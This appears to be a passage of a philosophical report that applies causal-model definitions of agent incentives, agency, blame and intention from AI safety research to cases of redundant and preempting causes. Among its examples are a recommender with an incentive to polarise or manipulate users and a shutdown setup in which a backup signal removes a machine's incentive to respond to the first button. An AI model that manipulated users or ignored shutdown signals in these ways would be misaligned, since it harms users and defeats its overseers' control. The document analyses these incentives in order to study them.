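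Pluralists argue that no single concept of causation serves every purpose. Hall's distinction between dependence and production was an early version of this view. A pluralist could say that the two companies that polluted the river are both causes for the purpose of assigning blame, while an engineer who wants to save the fish needs to know whether stopping one of them would have been enough. On this view, we can answer both questions without deciding which company "really" killed the fish.

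Pluralism explains why people disagree about some cases without supposing that one side is confused. But it is too easy to defend if we can add another concept whenever a definition fails, so we should say what each concept is for before looking at the cases. Purpose also can't resolve every dispute, because the assassin's shot and the surgeon's operation call for the same verdict even when we ask about both for the same reason.

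## Incentives and agents defined with causal models, 2019 to 2026

According to Hitchcock, the theory of rational choice survives preemption because people deciding what to do reason forward from each available act. Since 2019, AI researchers have used causal models to define incentives, and later agents, and their definitions also start from the available acts. We apply them by considering what would happen under a range of interventions, without having to work out which event produced an outcome. Backup causes do no harm to some of these definitions, but the two main definitions of an incentive still go wrong when there are redundant routes.

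These definitions are meant to predict behaviour. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give the example of a chess program, which often has an incentive to capture its opponent's queen. If the program is capable enough to do what helps it win, we can predict that it will try to capture the queen, even if we don't know how the program works. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, add that we can infer some incentives only from a causal model.

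### Decisions and utilities in a causal model

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use structural causal influence models, an idea they trace to a 2002 paper by the statistician Philip Dawid. Such a model is a structural causal model in which some variables are an agent's decisions and others its utility. It has four parts:

- A graph without loops, which has an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another and sorts the variables into decisions, utilities and the rest.
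- An exogenous variable for each variable in the graph.
- A function for every variable except the decisions, which computes its value from the variables with arrows into it and its exogenous variable.
- A probability distribution over the exogenous variables, which are independent of each other.

A decision has no equation until the agent adopts a policy, a rule for choosing based on what it observes. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent can observe the variable before deciding. Once we add a policy, we have an ordinary structural causal model and can intervene on it as before. A policy is optimal if it gives the highest expected total utility.

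Everitt and colleagues consider only models with a single decision, but that decision can be the choice of a whole policy for a long series of actions.

One of their examples is a system that recommends posts. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both the posts and the opinions affect how often the user clicks. The system's utility is the number of clicks. Its designers want it to choose posts that suit each user's interests, but not to make clicks easier to predict by polarising users.

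### Instrumental control incentives

Under an earlier definition, from 2019, an agent has an incentive to control a variable whenever the agent would gain from being able to set it at will. Carey and colleagues objected that a chess program would then always have an incentive to control whether its opponent resigns immediately, even if no move could bring that about. They wanted a definition that covers only what the agent can achieve through its decision.

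The new definition uses a nested counterfactual, in which one "what if" supplies a value for another. Let X_d be the value that X would take if the agent chose d. We calculate the nested counterfactual U[X ← X_d] in three steps:

- Set the decision to d and note the value of X.
- Go back to the model in which the agent follows its own policy.
- Set X to the value from the first step and compute the total utility.

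Suppose the recommender shows political posts. The nested counterfactual is the number of clicks those posts would get if the user had the opinions that apolitical posts would have produced. In this counterfactual, the alternative decision to show apolitical posts affects clicks only through the user's opinions.

There is an instrumental control incentive on X in a given decision context, meaning a given set of observations, if for every optimal policy:

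E(U[X ← X_d] | context) ≠ E(U | context)

Everitt and colleagues don't say whether this must hold for every d or only for some d. Carey and colleagues' earlier definition required only that it hold for some alternative decision. Everitt and colleagues must mean the same, because the two sides are equal when d is the decision the agent would have made anyway.

The definition leaves out side effects. If a recommender's posts make users tired but tiredness doesn't affect clicks, the recommender has no incentive to influence tiredness under this definition. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses a broader notion of an incentive to influence, which includes accidental side effects in order to be more cautious.

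### What the graph can and can't show

We often know which variables affect which without knowing the equations, so Everitt and colleagues proved a test that uses only the graph. A graph admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a path of arrows from the decision through X to a utility.

For the recommender, such a path runs through the user's influenced opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest instead rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The influenced opinions then have no path to the utility, so the graph no longer admits an incentive on them.

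A graph "admits" an incentive if some model with that graph has the incentive. If there is no path, no model with the graph has it. If there is a path, some equations create the incentive, but the actual equations may not.

Some papers state that an incentive exists when the graph test shows only that it is possible. Everitt and colleagues, after applying the test to their recommender, write that the user's influenced opinions have an instrumental control incentive. *MONA* (2025) does the same in a theorem about a training method that rewards each action for its immediate results and for an overseer's approval. The theorem states that an agent trained this way has a control incentive on the current state and rewards but not on later ones, while an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has one on all of them. Because the proof relies on the graph test, it establishes that the first agent has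 no control incentive on later states and rewards, which is the most important part for safety, but it shows only that the other incentives are possible.

Whether a model has the incentive depends on its equations, which is why redundant causes matter. The next two models, a later one about signals, and the calculations for all three are new to this report and do not come from Everitt and colleagues. They follow the wording of the definitions, taking d to be "some alternative decision".

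### Suzy decides whether to throw

Let Suzy be an agent who wants the bottle broken, and let throwing cost her an effort worth 0.1. Billy will throw in any case. If D is her decision, the equations are:

- BT = 1
- SH = D
- BH = BT ∧ ¬SH
- BS = SH ∨ BH
- U = BS − 0.1 × D

If she throws, her utility is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If she doesn't, Billy's rock breaks the bottle and her utility is 1, so her only optimal policy is not to throw. To look for control incentives, we give each variable the value it would have if she threw, while she still doesn't throw.

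| Variable | Actual value | Value if Suzy threw | Utility with that value | Control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SH (her rock hits) | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| BS (the bottle shatters) | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| BH (his rock hits) | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The first two results are sensible. Suzy has no reason to hit the bottle when Billy is about to break it for her. If we remove Billy by setting BT to 0, throwing becomes optimal and gives her a utility of 0.9. Setting SH to 0 would then reduce it to −0.1, so she has an incentive on SH and, for the same reason, on BS.

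She can also cause the shattering without having an incentive to. Suppose she enjoys throwing, so that D adds 0.1 to her utility instead of subtracting it. She now throws, and her rock breaks the bottle. But there is no control incentive on SH, BH or BS, because Billy's rock would break the bottle if hers didn't. This seems to be the right conclusion about her incentives, although it would be the old mistake to conclude for the same reason that her throw didn't cause the shattering.

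The incentive on BH in the original version is odder. We get it by supposing that neither Billy's rock nor Suzy's hits, a combination she can't bring about, much as we earlier put the train on neither track. The bottle breaks whichever option she chooses, and she gains only 0.1 by not throwing. This weakens the possible defense that Suzy gets her broken bottle by letting Billy's rock through.

The incentive also disappears if throwing carries no penalty. Throwing and not throwing are then both optimal, and the definition requires the inequality to hold for every optimal policy. The inequality fails when Suzy throws, because her rock has already broken the bottle, so giving BH the value it would have had if she hadn't thrown changes nothing.

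### Two routes to the same utility

In the second model, one decision affects utility by two routes, each of which is enough:

- X₁ = D
- X₂ = D
- U = X₁ ∨ X₂

The only optimal policy is D = 1, which gives X₁ = 1, X₂ = 1 and U = 1. If the agent had chosen 0, X₁ would have been 0. If X₁ is set to 0 while the agent still chooses 1, X₂ is still 1, so U = 0 ∨ 1 = 1. The utility hasn't changed, so there is no control incentive on X₁. By the same calculation, there is none on X₂.

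Yet the agent gets its utility only through these two variables. If an alarming post makes a user both angry and curious, and either feeling is enough to produce a click, a designer who applied the definition to each feeling separately would conclude that the recommender had no incentive to cause either.

Hitchcock's first definition of causation failed in the same way when Suzy threw two rocks with one hand. The nested counterfactual changes only the influence that passes through X and leaves every other route as it was. Everitt and colleagues say that this counterfactual corresponds to what Pearl called a natural indirect effect, the part of an effect that travels through one variable. When two routes are redundant, each can have an indirect effect of zero although the total effect is large, because the other route still produces the outcome.

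Everitt and colleagues explain the definition as a test of whether it would matter to the agent if it could use its decision to influence X independently of everything else the decision affects. For X₁ it would not matter, so the definition matches this explanation. The problem arises when we use the definition to judge whether the agent uses X₁ as a means to an end.

The failure occurs only when the redundancy is exact. If each route works only 90% of the time, independently of the other, the agent's expected utility is 0.99, and cutting one route reduces it to 0.9. Because the definition requires only that the two numbers differ, both incentives are present again. Anyone who estimated the numbers from data could still mistake a small difference for none.

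The graph test also avoids the failure, since it flags every variable on a path from the decision to the utility, and both X₁ and X₂ are on one. Another way is to replace X₁ and X₂ with one variable whose value is the pair. Choosing 0 would make the pair (0, 0) and the utility 0, so there is an incentive on the pair. But then the verdict depends on whether the modeller treated the two as one variable. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention with sets of outcomes, and under its definition the agent intends both X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 1.

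### Response incentives

The other incentive that Everitt and colleagues define, the response incentive, concerns what an agent reacts to. A policy responds to a variable X if, in some setting of the exogenous variables, intervening on X would change the decision. There is a response incentive on X if every optimal policy responds to X.

Their example is a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. In this hypothetical example, race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects the student's later grades. Gender has no effect on grades. The model's inputs include gender and high school but not race. Any optimal policy uses the high school, so there is a response incentive on race even though race is not an input. There is no response incentive on gender, which is an input but isn't needed for the prediction.

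One standard of fairness counts a decision as unfair if changing the person's race or gender would have changed it. Everitt and colleagues proved that every optimal policy is unfair in this sense if and only if there is a response incentive on the attribute. In their example, removing the model's access to the high school removes the incentive on race.

To test a graph for a response incentive on X, we first delete the arrow into the decision from any observation that can't help the agent. The graph admits a response incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows from X to the decision remains.

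An observation can't improve a decision if every path from it to the utilities that the decision affects is blocked once we know the decision and the other observations. A path can follow arrows in either direction. A known variable blocks a path if it comes between a cause and its effect, or is a common cause of its two neighbours on the path. A variable that both its neighbours affect blocks the path unless we know its value or the value of something it influences. In the university example, gender's only connection to the accuracy of the prediction runs through the prediction, which we know, so we delete the arrow from gender to the prediction.

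### Two signals that always agree

Suppose that the people in charge of a machine sometimes want it to stop. Let W be 1 if they do and 0 if they don't, with equal probability. Two signals report W to the machine, which chooses D, with D = 1 for stopping:

- S₁ = W
- S₂ = W
- U = 1 if D = W, and otherwise 0

Following the first signal, S₁, is optimal because it is always right. A machine that does this ignores S₂, so changing S₂ alone would not change its decision, and there is no response incentive on S₂. Following S₂ is also optimal, so there is no response incentive on S₁ either.

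There is a response incentive on W, since changing W changes both signals. Every optimal policy must respond to at least one signal. When S₁ is 0 and S₂ is 1, the machine must either carry on or stop. If it carries on, then changing S₁ to 0 when both signals are 1 changes its decision. If it stops, then changing S₂ to 1 when both are 0 changes its decision. However, neither signal affects the decision under every optimal policy.

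Everitt and colleagues note that we may want a system to have an incentive to respond to its shutdown button. A machine with only one button would have that incentive, but adding a second button as a backup removes the incentive to respond to the first. If the second button's wire broke, a machine that had learned to follow only that button would keep running even though the first still worked. Occasional errors in the signals needn't restore the incentive. If each signal is right 90% of the time, independently of the other, following either one alone is still an optimal policy.

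The verdict is defensible, because optimality alone doesn't determine which signal the machine will follow. But we learn little from the absence of a response incentive. If one signal were an applicant's gender and the other a perfect proxy for it, there would be no response incentive on gender, even though a trained model could still be using it.

The graph test is again more conservative. Each signal is connected to the utility through W, which the machine doesn't observe, and knowing the other signal doesn't block that path. So we keep both arrows, and the graph admits a response incentive on S₁, S₂ and W.

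### What makes something an agent

So far we have assumed that we know which variables are decisions and which are utilities. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) try to identify these variables by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

They contrast a firm that sets its price to maximise profit with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The firm would probably charge a different price if customers became more sensitive to price and it knew this, whereas the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Only the firm is therefore an agent, even though both may be ideal for producing a certain outcome.

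An earlier definition, by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, counted a system as an agent if we could describe its behaviour more briefly by giving its goal. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition depends only on what the system actually does, so it may count a rock as an agent. The definition also has trouble with simple choices, because the description of a choice between left and right is already so short that giving the goal can't shorten it.

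Their own example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so with probability 0.25 it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. If the probability that the cheese is on the right changes to 0.1 and the mouse has time to learn this, the two chances swap and the mouse goes left.

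Kenton and colleagues represent such changes by giving every ordinary variable a mechanism variable, which specifies how the ordinary variable depends on the variables with arrows into it. The mechanism for the mouse's position is the chance of slipping, and the mechanism for its choice is its decision rule. The resulting mechanised graph can include arrows between mechanisms. An arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's decision rule means that the mouse would choose differently if the cheese were usually somewhere else.

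An intervention can therefore change either an ordinary variable or a mechanism. Moving the cheese once without the mouse knowing changes an ordinary variable, and the mouse's decision rule stays the same. If we move the cheese in every trial, we change a mechanism, and the mouse can adapt.

### The discovery procedure

Kenton and colleagues find the arrows and then the agents as follows:

- Take two variables, which may be mechanisms, and hold all the others fixed. Change the first, and draw an arrow to the second if its distribution changes. Try every combination of values for the variables held fixed before deciding that there is no arrow.
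- Call an arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V terminal if it meets two conditions. V's mechanism must still respond when W no longer affects anything further on, and it must stop responding when V no longer affects anything.
- Label V a decision and W a utility whenever a terminal arrow runs from W's mechanism to V's.
- Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them.

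The first condition for a terminal arrow distinguishes what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. The mouse adapts to the chance of slipping, but it would stop caring about its position if position no longer affected whether it got the cheese. The second condition requires the system to adapt for the sake of the effects it has.

Kenton and colleagues proved that the procedure recovers the correct graph of agents, decisions and utilities under five assumptions. Among other things, agents must choose optimally after every change to a mechanism and break ties between equally good rules consistently. The experimenter must also be able to replace any mechanism with any deterministic function of the same variables, which is impossible in many real systems.

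### How the procedure handles redundant routes

Because the procedure tries every combination of fixed values, it can detect an effect through one route that the other route would hide. If X₂ keeps copying the decision, the agent's choice may not change when we change how X₁ works. But one of the combinations makes X₂ always 0, so the agent's utility depends only on X₁. The agent then chooses 1 if X₁ copies the decision and 0 if X₁ does the opposite. We therefore draw an arrow from the mechanism of X₁ to the decision rule, and by the same reasoning one from the mechanism of X₂.

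The proof by Kenton and colleagues uses the same device. To show that the procedure will find a given decision, they choose a route from that decision to a utility and ensure that nothing off the route depends on the decision.

Suzy's case shows why changing only one mechanism isn't enough. If Billy is still going to throw, the bottle breaks whether or not Suzy's rock hits it, so she never throws. An experimenter who changed only how her rock behaves would see no change in what she does. If the experimenter also stops Billy from throwing, Suzy throws when her rock would hit but not when it would miss.

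The table compares the procedure with the two tests for incentives. The last column records whether the decision rule adapts to the variable's mechanism when we hold the other mechanisms at suitable settings.

| Model | Variable | This model has the incentive | The graph admits it | The decision rule adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy and Billy | SH, BS | No | Yes | Yes |
| Suzy and Billy | BH | Yes | Yes | Yes |
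| Two routes | X₁, X₂ | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two signals | S₁, S₂ | No | Yes | Yes |

The graph test and the discovery procedure, in the last two columns, therefore escape preemption because they cover ranges of interventions. The graph test covers every set of equations that fits the graph, and the discovery procedure covers every setting of the other mechanisms. The instrumental control incentive, in the third column, is still vulnerable to preemption. When we calculate it, we leave the other routes as they are under an optimal policy, so a redundant route can hide the one we are testing.

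The original Halpern-Pearl definition also allowed suppositions about things that never happened, which is why it gave the wrong result in the case of the gun that nobody fired. Allowing them is harmless here, because whether a second route was active on a particular occasion affects what caused the outcome but not whether the agent would adapt if that route were closed.

This protection requires testing many combinations, however. In Suzy's model, Billy's throw has 2 possible mechanisms. BH and BS each depend on two other variables, so each has 16. To rule out an arrow from the mechanism of SH to Suzy's decision rule, we would have to try 2 × 16 × 16 = 512 combinations, even before changing what she wants. Kenton and colleagues mention more efficient methods, though these usually need further assumptions.

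An agent can adapt to a variable without trying to control it. Suzy's decision rule also adapts to whether Billy will throw, which she can't affect. We have to combine the last column with the graph to find out which variables she might be trying to influence.

### A backup that prevents adaptation

Kenton and colleagues' definition is still open to another kind of preemption. Whether a system would adapt is a question about its dispositions, and Hitchcock included dispositions among the things that simple counterfactual theories get wrong when there is a backup.

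We can adapt the mouse example to show this. Suppose that an experimenter wants the mouse to go right. While the cheese is usually on the right, he does nothing. If it were usually on the left, he would tamper with the mouse's brain to keep it going right. The mouse still goes right because the cheese is there, and it seems just as much an agent as before. But if we moved the cheese in every trial, the mouse's decision rule would not change. The experimenter has the same role as the neuroscientist in Frankfurt's story about Jones.

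If the model has a variable for the experimenter's interference, the procedure can identify the mouse as an agent. We hold the mechanism of that variable at "never interferes", move the cheese, and see the mouse adapt. If the variable is missing, nothing we do to the cheese or the ice changes the mouse's decision rule, so the procedure finds no agent. The Halpern-Pearl definitions likewise needed a variable for B's shot in the two-assassins case.

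### How far the verdict depends on the variables

Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on which variables the causal model includes. They illustrate this with a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its reading is correct.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
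| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

They don't find any of these results unreasonable. Someone decided what kind of thermometer to make, so in a model that omits the blueprint, the thermometer can represent that decision. Their advice on choosing variables includes Halpern and Hitchcock's rule against using logically related ones.

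Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on whether we include the process that created it. An existing thermostat is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the heater began to cool the room. But its designers would have made a different thermostat if they had known the heater would do this, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the training of a reinforcement learning system as an agent, but generally not the trained policy, which stays fixed. They count humans as agents partly because we can tell a person that the consequences of an action have changed. It seems to follow that a trained language model would also count if it reliably acted differently when we told it about such a change.

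The choice of variables can hide an incentive too. In one common training method, an actor chooses actions on the advice of a critic, which aims only to predict the reward for each action accurately. The actor aims only to follow that advice. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that if we treat only the critic as an agent, the graph admits no control incentive on the state of the world or on the reward. But the system as a whole is clearly trying to influence both. The discovery procedure finds two agents, so the definition for a single agent doesn't apply. A simpler graph that treats the whole system as one agent does admit the incentive.

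Another of their examples challenges Everitt and colleagues' fix for the recommender. Rewarding predicted clicks removes the path from the user's influenced opinions to the utility. But suppose the designers train the predictor on past clicks. If users reacted to posts differently, the predictor would be different, and so would the recommender's policy. The recommender would therefore be adapting to how its posts influence people. Everitt and colleagues had warned that the predictor must not reflect the effects of changed opinions, but their graph is the same whether or not it does.

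Kenton and colleagues conclude that we can't trust the graph tests unless only decision rules depend on other mechanisms. This condition applies even to the tests' strongest result, that there is no incentive where there is no path.

The discovery procedure gives wrong results when its assumptions fail. If a human and a robot share a utility, it treats all their decisions as those of one agent. If each of two agents can affect only the other's utility, it can misclassify one agent's decision as an ordinary variable. Existing definitions of incentives cover a single agent with a single decision. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) proposes using mechanised graphs to extend them to several agents and decisions.

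### Degrees of goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a score for goal-directedness, whereas the discovery procedure gives a yes-or-no answer. The score measures how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by assuming it chooses at random. To avoid assuming more than the goal itself, they make the prediction as random as possible for a given level of success. They can also search many possible goals for the one that best predicts the system's decisions.

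Redundant routes don't lower this score. In the model with two routes, the agent always chooses 1. The goal of making X₁ equal to 1 predicts this perfectly, as does the same goal for X₂, so both get the highest score possible for a choice between two options, which is log 2. But the score has the opposite weakness to the control incentive, because it can be as high for a side effect as for a means. If a third variable also copied the decision and had no effect on utility, the goal of making it 1 would predict the agent's choice just as well, since the score depends only on what the agent does. Kenton and colleagues' procedure can tell a means from a side effect because it also considers how the agent would adapt. The agent would change its decision rule if X₁ were its only route to utility and began to work in reverse, but not if the side effect began to work in reverse.

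## Intention, blame and harm defined through causation, 2004 to 2026

We test for agency by considering how a system would behave across many situations. After an accident, though, we usually want to know whether the driver meant to hit the pedestrian on that occasion, whether she is to blame, and whether she harmed him. To answer, we need to know what she caused, or have some substitute for that judgment, so backup causes become a problem again.

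### Eleven votes to none

Actual causation is all or nothing, but responsibility seems to come in degrees. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a measure that he and the computer scientist Hana Chockler published in 2004. If A is a cause of B, its degree of responsibility for B is

1 / (N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of changes we have to make before B counterfactually depends on A. If A is not a cause of B, its degree is 0.

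In one example, Mr B beats Mr G by 11 votes to 0, so no single vote made a difference. If five of B's voters had chosen G, B would have won by 6 to 5, and each of his six remaining votes would have been decisive. N is therefore 5, and each of the 11 voters has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If B had actually won by 6 to 5, N would be 0 and each of his six voters would have a degree of responsibility of 1.

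The measure's results depend on which Halpern-Pearl definition is used, and that choice is disputed. Each of the 11 votes is a cause under the updated definition but not under the modified one, which therefore gives every voter 0 unless we extend the measure to parts of causes. Any six of the votes form a joint cause, and dividing responsibility equally among six voters gives 1/6 again.

The choice matters more in Livengood's election with 17, 2 and 0 votes, where the updated definition makes the runner-up's two votes causes of the victory. Eight of the winner's votes have to change before the victory depends on either of those two, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/9. Each of the winner's own votes has a degree of 1/8, because seven other votes have to change before the victory depends on it. The people who voted for the runner-up are therefore almost as responsible for the victory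 as the people who voted for the winner. Under the modified definition, the runner-up's voters have a degree of 0.

Halpern can't put this disagreement down to the choice of model, because the model is the same and only the definition has changed.

Chockler and Halpern also defined a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility an agent should expect to have, given what she knows or ought to know. For example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, who dies. Only one of them has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

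### Blame without actual causation

Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, written with the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner, defines blameworthiness with probabilities instead. If an agent does a when she could have done a′, the first step is to calculate how much more likely her choice made the outcome φ:

δ = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′))

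The degree of blameworthiness of a for φ, relative to a′, is then

δ × (K − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / K,

where c is the cost of an action to the agent. K is a number larger than any of these costs, and the larger it is, the less the costs matter. The overall degree is the highest that any alternative gives. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ is 1. With K at 100 and the cost of Bob's life at 95, his degree of blameworthiness for Tom's death is only 0.05.

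For the marksmen, this agrees with the degree of blame. If one had refused to fire, the chance of death would have fallen from 1 to 0.9, so each is blameworthy to degree 0.1 if we ignore costs.

Degree of responsibility and degree of blameworthiness can differ when there is a backup cause. In a version of Frankfurt's story, Jones poisons Smith. Black also wants Smith dead, and would have persuaded Jones to shoot Smith if Jones hadn't poisoned him. The poisoning is an actual cause of the death because, if we hold fixed that Black did not intervene, Smith would have lived without it. Jones's degree of responsibility is 1, or 1/2 if holding a fact fixed counts as a change. But if Black was certain to succeed, Smith would have died whether or not Jones poisoned him, so Jones's degree of blameworthiness is 0.

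Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable and reply that real backups are never certain to work. They compare Jones to someone who votes for a candidate whom the army would try to install if the vote went the other way. The less likely the army is to succeed, the more blameworthy the voter is for the result.

This reply is weak when applied to a killing, because if Black would have succeeded 99 times in 100, Jones's degree of blameworthiness is still only 0.01. Jones can use that number before he acts to judge how much his choice matters, but a court needs to know afterwards whether he killed Smith. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner draw the same distinction between forward-looking and backward-looking judgments. They treat causation, blameworthiness and intention as separate components of moral responsibility, so a low degree of blameworthiness need not excuse Jones.

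Groups raise a related difficulty. If every fisherman expects the others to overfish, each has a low degree of blameworthiness when the stock collapses. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest treating the fishermen as a single agent, whose degree of blameworthiness is close to 1, and then dividing the blame using Chockler and Halpern's measure, which reintroduces actual causation. They say that other counterfactual definitions of causation could replace the one they use without affecting the rest of their definitions. This is true of blameworthiness and intention, but not of this way of dividing blame.

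### What an agent acts for

Their definition of intention starts from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if she would not have acted had her action made no difference to it. Suppose Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who is having lunch with Sibella. Louis would not plant the bomb if nothing he did could affect Rufus, but he would still plant it if it could not affect Sibella. He therefore intends Rufus's death but not Sibella's.

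The thought needs refining if Louis wants both of them dead. He would then plant the bomb for Sibella's sake even if Rufus was going to die anyway, and the other way round, so he would seem to intend neither death. The definition therefore uses sets of outcomes. An agent intends to affect the variables in O by doing a if some set O′ that includes O meets two conditions:

- If the variables in O′ were guaranteed the values that a would give them, some alternative action would be at least as good for the agent as a.
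- No smaller set within O′ has this property.

An agent intends to bring about a particular value of a variable O if she intends to affect O, considers that value possible, and expects no other possible value to be better for her.

In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention, the modeller chooses which alternatives to compare with the action taken. In one example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, and turns down another that pays the same and would please his parents. If the alternative is having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but if it is the other job, he intends only to impress her. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that this freedom might look ad hoc, but reply that the comparison should usually be with a default action, such as doing nothing, or with what society considers the moral choice. Normality therefore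 affects what a person counts as intending, because it helps determine the alternatives.

What an agent intends also depends on the choice of variables. In one example, an agent diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before it can kill five others. The agent intends the hit but not the death if the model has a separate variable for each, but intends the death if a single variable covers both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this, and think the single variable is appropriate for an agent who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

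### The 2024 revision

Ward and colleagues found two faults in the rule about the best possible value, using the example of an algorithm that recommends videos and gains utility when the user keeps watching. The algorithm can hold the user's attention with addictive videos. It gains even more utility when the user falls asleep with the app running, but it can't make this happen. Under the 2018 definition, the algorithm intends only the outcome in which the user falls asleep. This outcome counts as intended even though the algorithm can't influence it, while holding the user's attention, the reason it showed the addictive videos, does not.

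Under one definition, an agent who chooses an action intends an outcome of it if another action would have been just as good had it guaranteed the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

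The formal version uses a structural causal influence model that represents what the agent believes. A setting is a full list of values for the exogenous variables. An agent with policy π intentionally causes the outcomes of O in setting e if there are a set Y that includes O, a set of settings for each variable in Y, and an alternative policy π̂, such that:

- The settings chosen for each variable in O include e.
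- E(U under π) ≤ E(U under π̂, with each variable in Y fixed, in its chosen settings, at the value π would give it).
- No smaller choice of variables or settings satisfies this inequality.

Requiring the set of variables to be minimal excludes side effects from what an agent intends. If Alice gives to charity for three reasons that are jointly necessary, she intends all three results but not the newsletter she also receives. The settings must also be minimal, which excludes lucky outcomes, such as the user falling asleep.

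Ward and colleagues also proved that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model, under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. As a corollary, an agent never intentionally causes an outcome that would have happened whatever policy it followed.

### An assassin with a colleague

That corollary resembles the but-for test, so the calculations here apply Ward and colleagues' formal definition to an agent with a backup, a case they don't discuss.

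An assassin knows that her colleague will shoot the dictator if she doesn't. The death is worth 1 to her, and she gets a fee worth 0.1 for firing. Let A be her shot, F her colleague's, P the fee and D the death:

- F = ¬A
- P = A
- D = A ∨ F
- U = D + 0.1 × P

If she fires, her utility is 1.1. To find out what she intends, we suppose that she doesn't fire, guarantee some of the results of firing, and see when her utility reaches 1.1.

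| What we guarantee if she doesn't fire | Utility with the colleague there | Utility without him |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| The death | 1 | 1 |
| The fee | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| The death and the fee | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Without the colleague as backup, she needs both guarantees, so she intends both the death and the fee. With him there, a guarantee of the fee is enough. A set that also contains the death is not minimal, so she doesn't intend the death, even though her aims, her shot and its result are the same in both cases.

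This verdict is somewhat plausible. She knew the dictator would die anyway, so his death gave her no reason to fire, and she fired for the money. If the fee depends on her bullet hitting him, and the model has a variable for the hit, she also intends the hit. But most people would say that an assassin who shoots and kills a man she wants dead intends his death.

The problem remains when she is unsure about her colleague. If there is no fee and she thinks there is a 10% chance that he is ready to fire, her expected utility is 1 if she fires and 0.1 if she doesn't. Guaranteeing the death only in the settings where he isn't ready raises the expected utility of not firing to 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, which is enough to match firing. The minimal choice therefore leaves out the settings where he is ready. If he was in fact ready, the rule that excludes the sleeping user as luck also implies that she did not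 intentionally cause the death, even though her own bullet caused it. If he wasn't ready, she did cause it intentionally, although her state of mind was the same.

A different preference reverses the verdict. Suppose again that she is certain her colleague will fire if she doesn't, but now she wants to spare him from killing anyone, so U = D − 0.5 × F. Firing gives her 1, and not firing gives her 0.5. We then try the guarantees again:

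- If we guarantee only the death, her colleague still fires, and her utility is 0.5.
- If we guarantee only that her colleague doesn't fire, nobody shoots the dictator, and her utility is 0.
- If we guarantee both, her utility is 1.

Only the two together are enough, so she intends the death, although the dictator would have died whatever she did. This contradicts the corollary, whose proof assumes that a decision can't be an actual cause of an outcome that doesn't depend on it. Preemption cases refute that assumption. The proof of the main theorem relies on the same but-for test, but we can repair it by holding fixed the other outcomes the agent intends. If we hold fixed that the colleague doesn't fire, the death depends on her shot.

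Whether a killer with a backup who is certain to succeed intends the death therefore depends on more than minimality. It also depends on whether she cares who does the killing, which seems irrelevant. The 2018 definition has the same feature. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner write that Jones intends to kill Smith even if Black is certain to succeed. Their definition implies this if Jones would rather poison Smith than shoot him. If he cares only about the death, doing nothing is just as good, so by their definition he doesn't intend it.

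### Two means to one end

Cases with redundant means to the same end cause less trouble. In one such case, a recommender's alarming post makes a user both angry and curious, and either feeling alone is enough for a click. The recommender has no instrumental control incentive on either feeling.

To test whether the recommender intends the user's anger, we suppose that it doesn't show the post, so the user doesn't click. If the user were guaranteed to be angry anyway, they would click, and not showing the post would be just as good as showing it. The recommender therefore intends the anger, and by the same reasoning it intends the curiosity. It doesn't intend the two as a pair, because a set containing both is not minimal, but a designer who checked each feeling separately would find that the recommender intends each one.

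If the recommender doesn't show the post, neither feeling occurs, so guaranteeing either one changes what happens under that alternative. This differs from the assassin's case, where guaranteeing the death adds nothing because her colleague kills the dictator if she doesn't fire.

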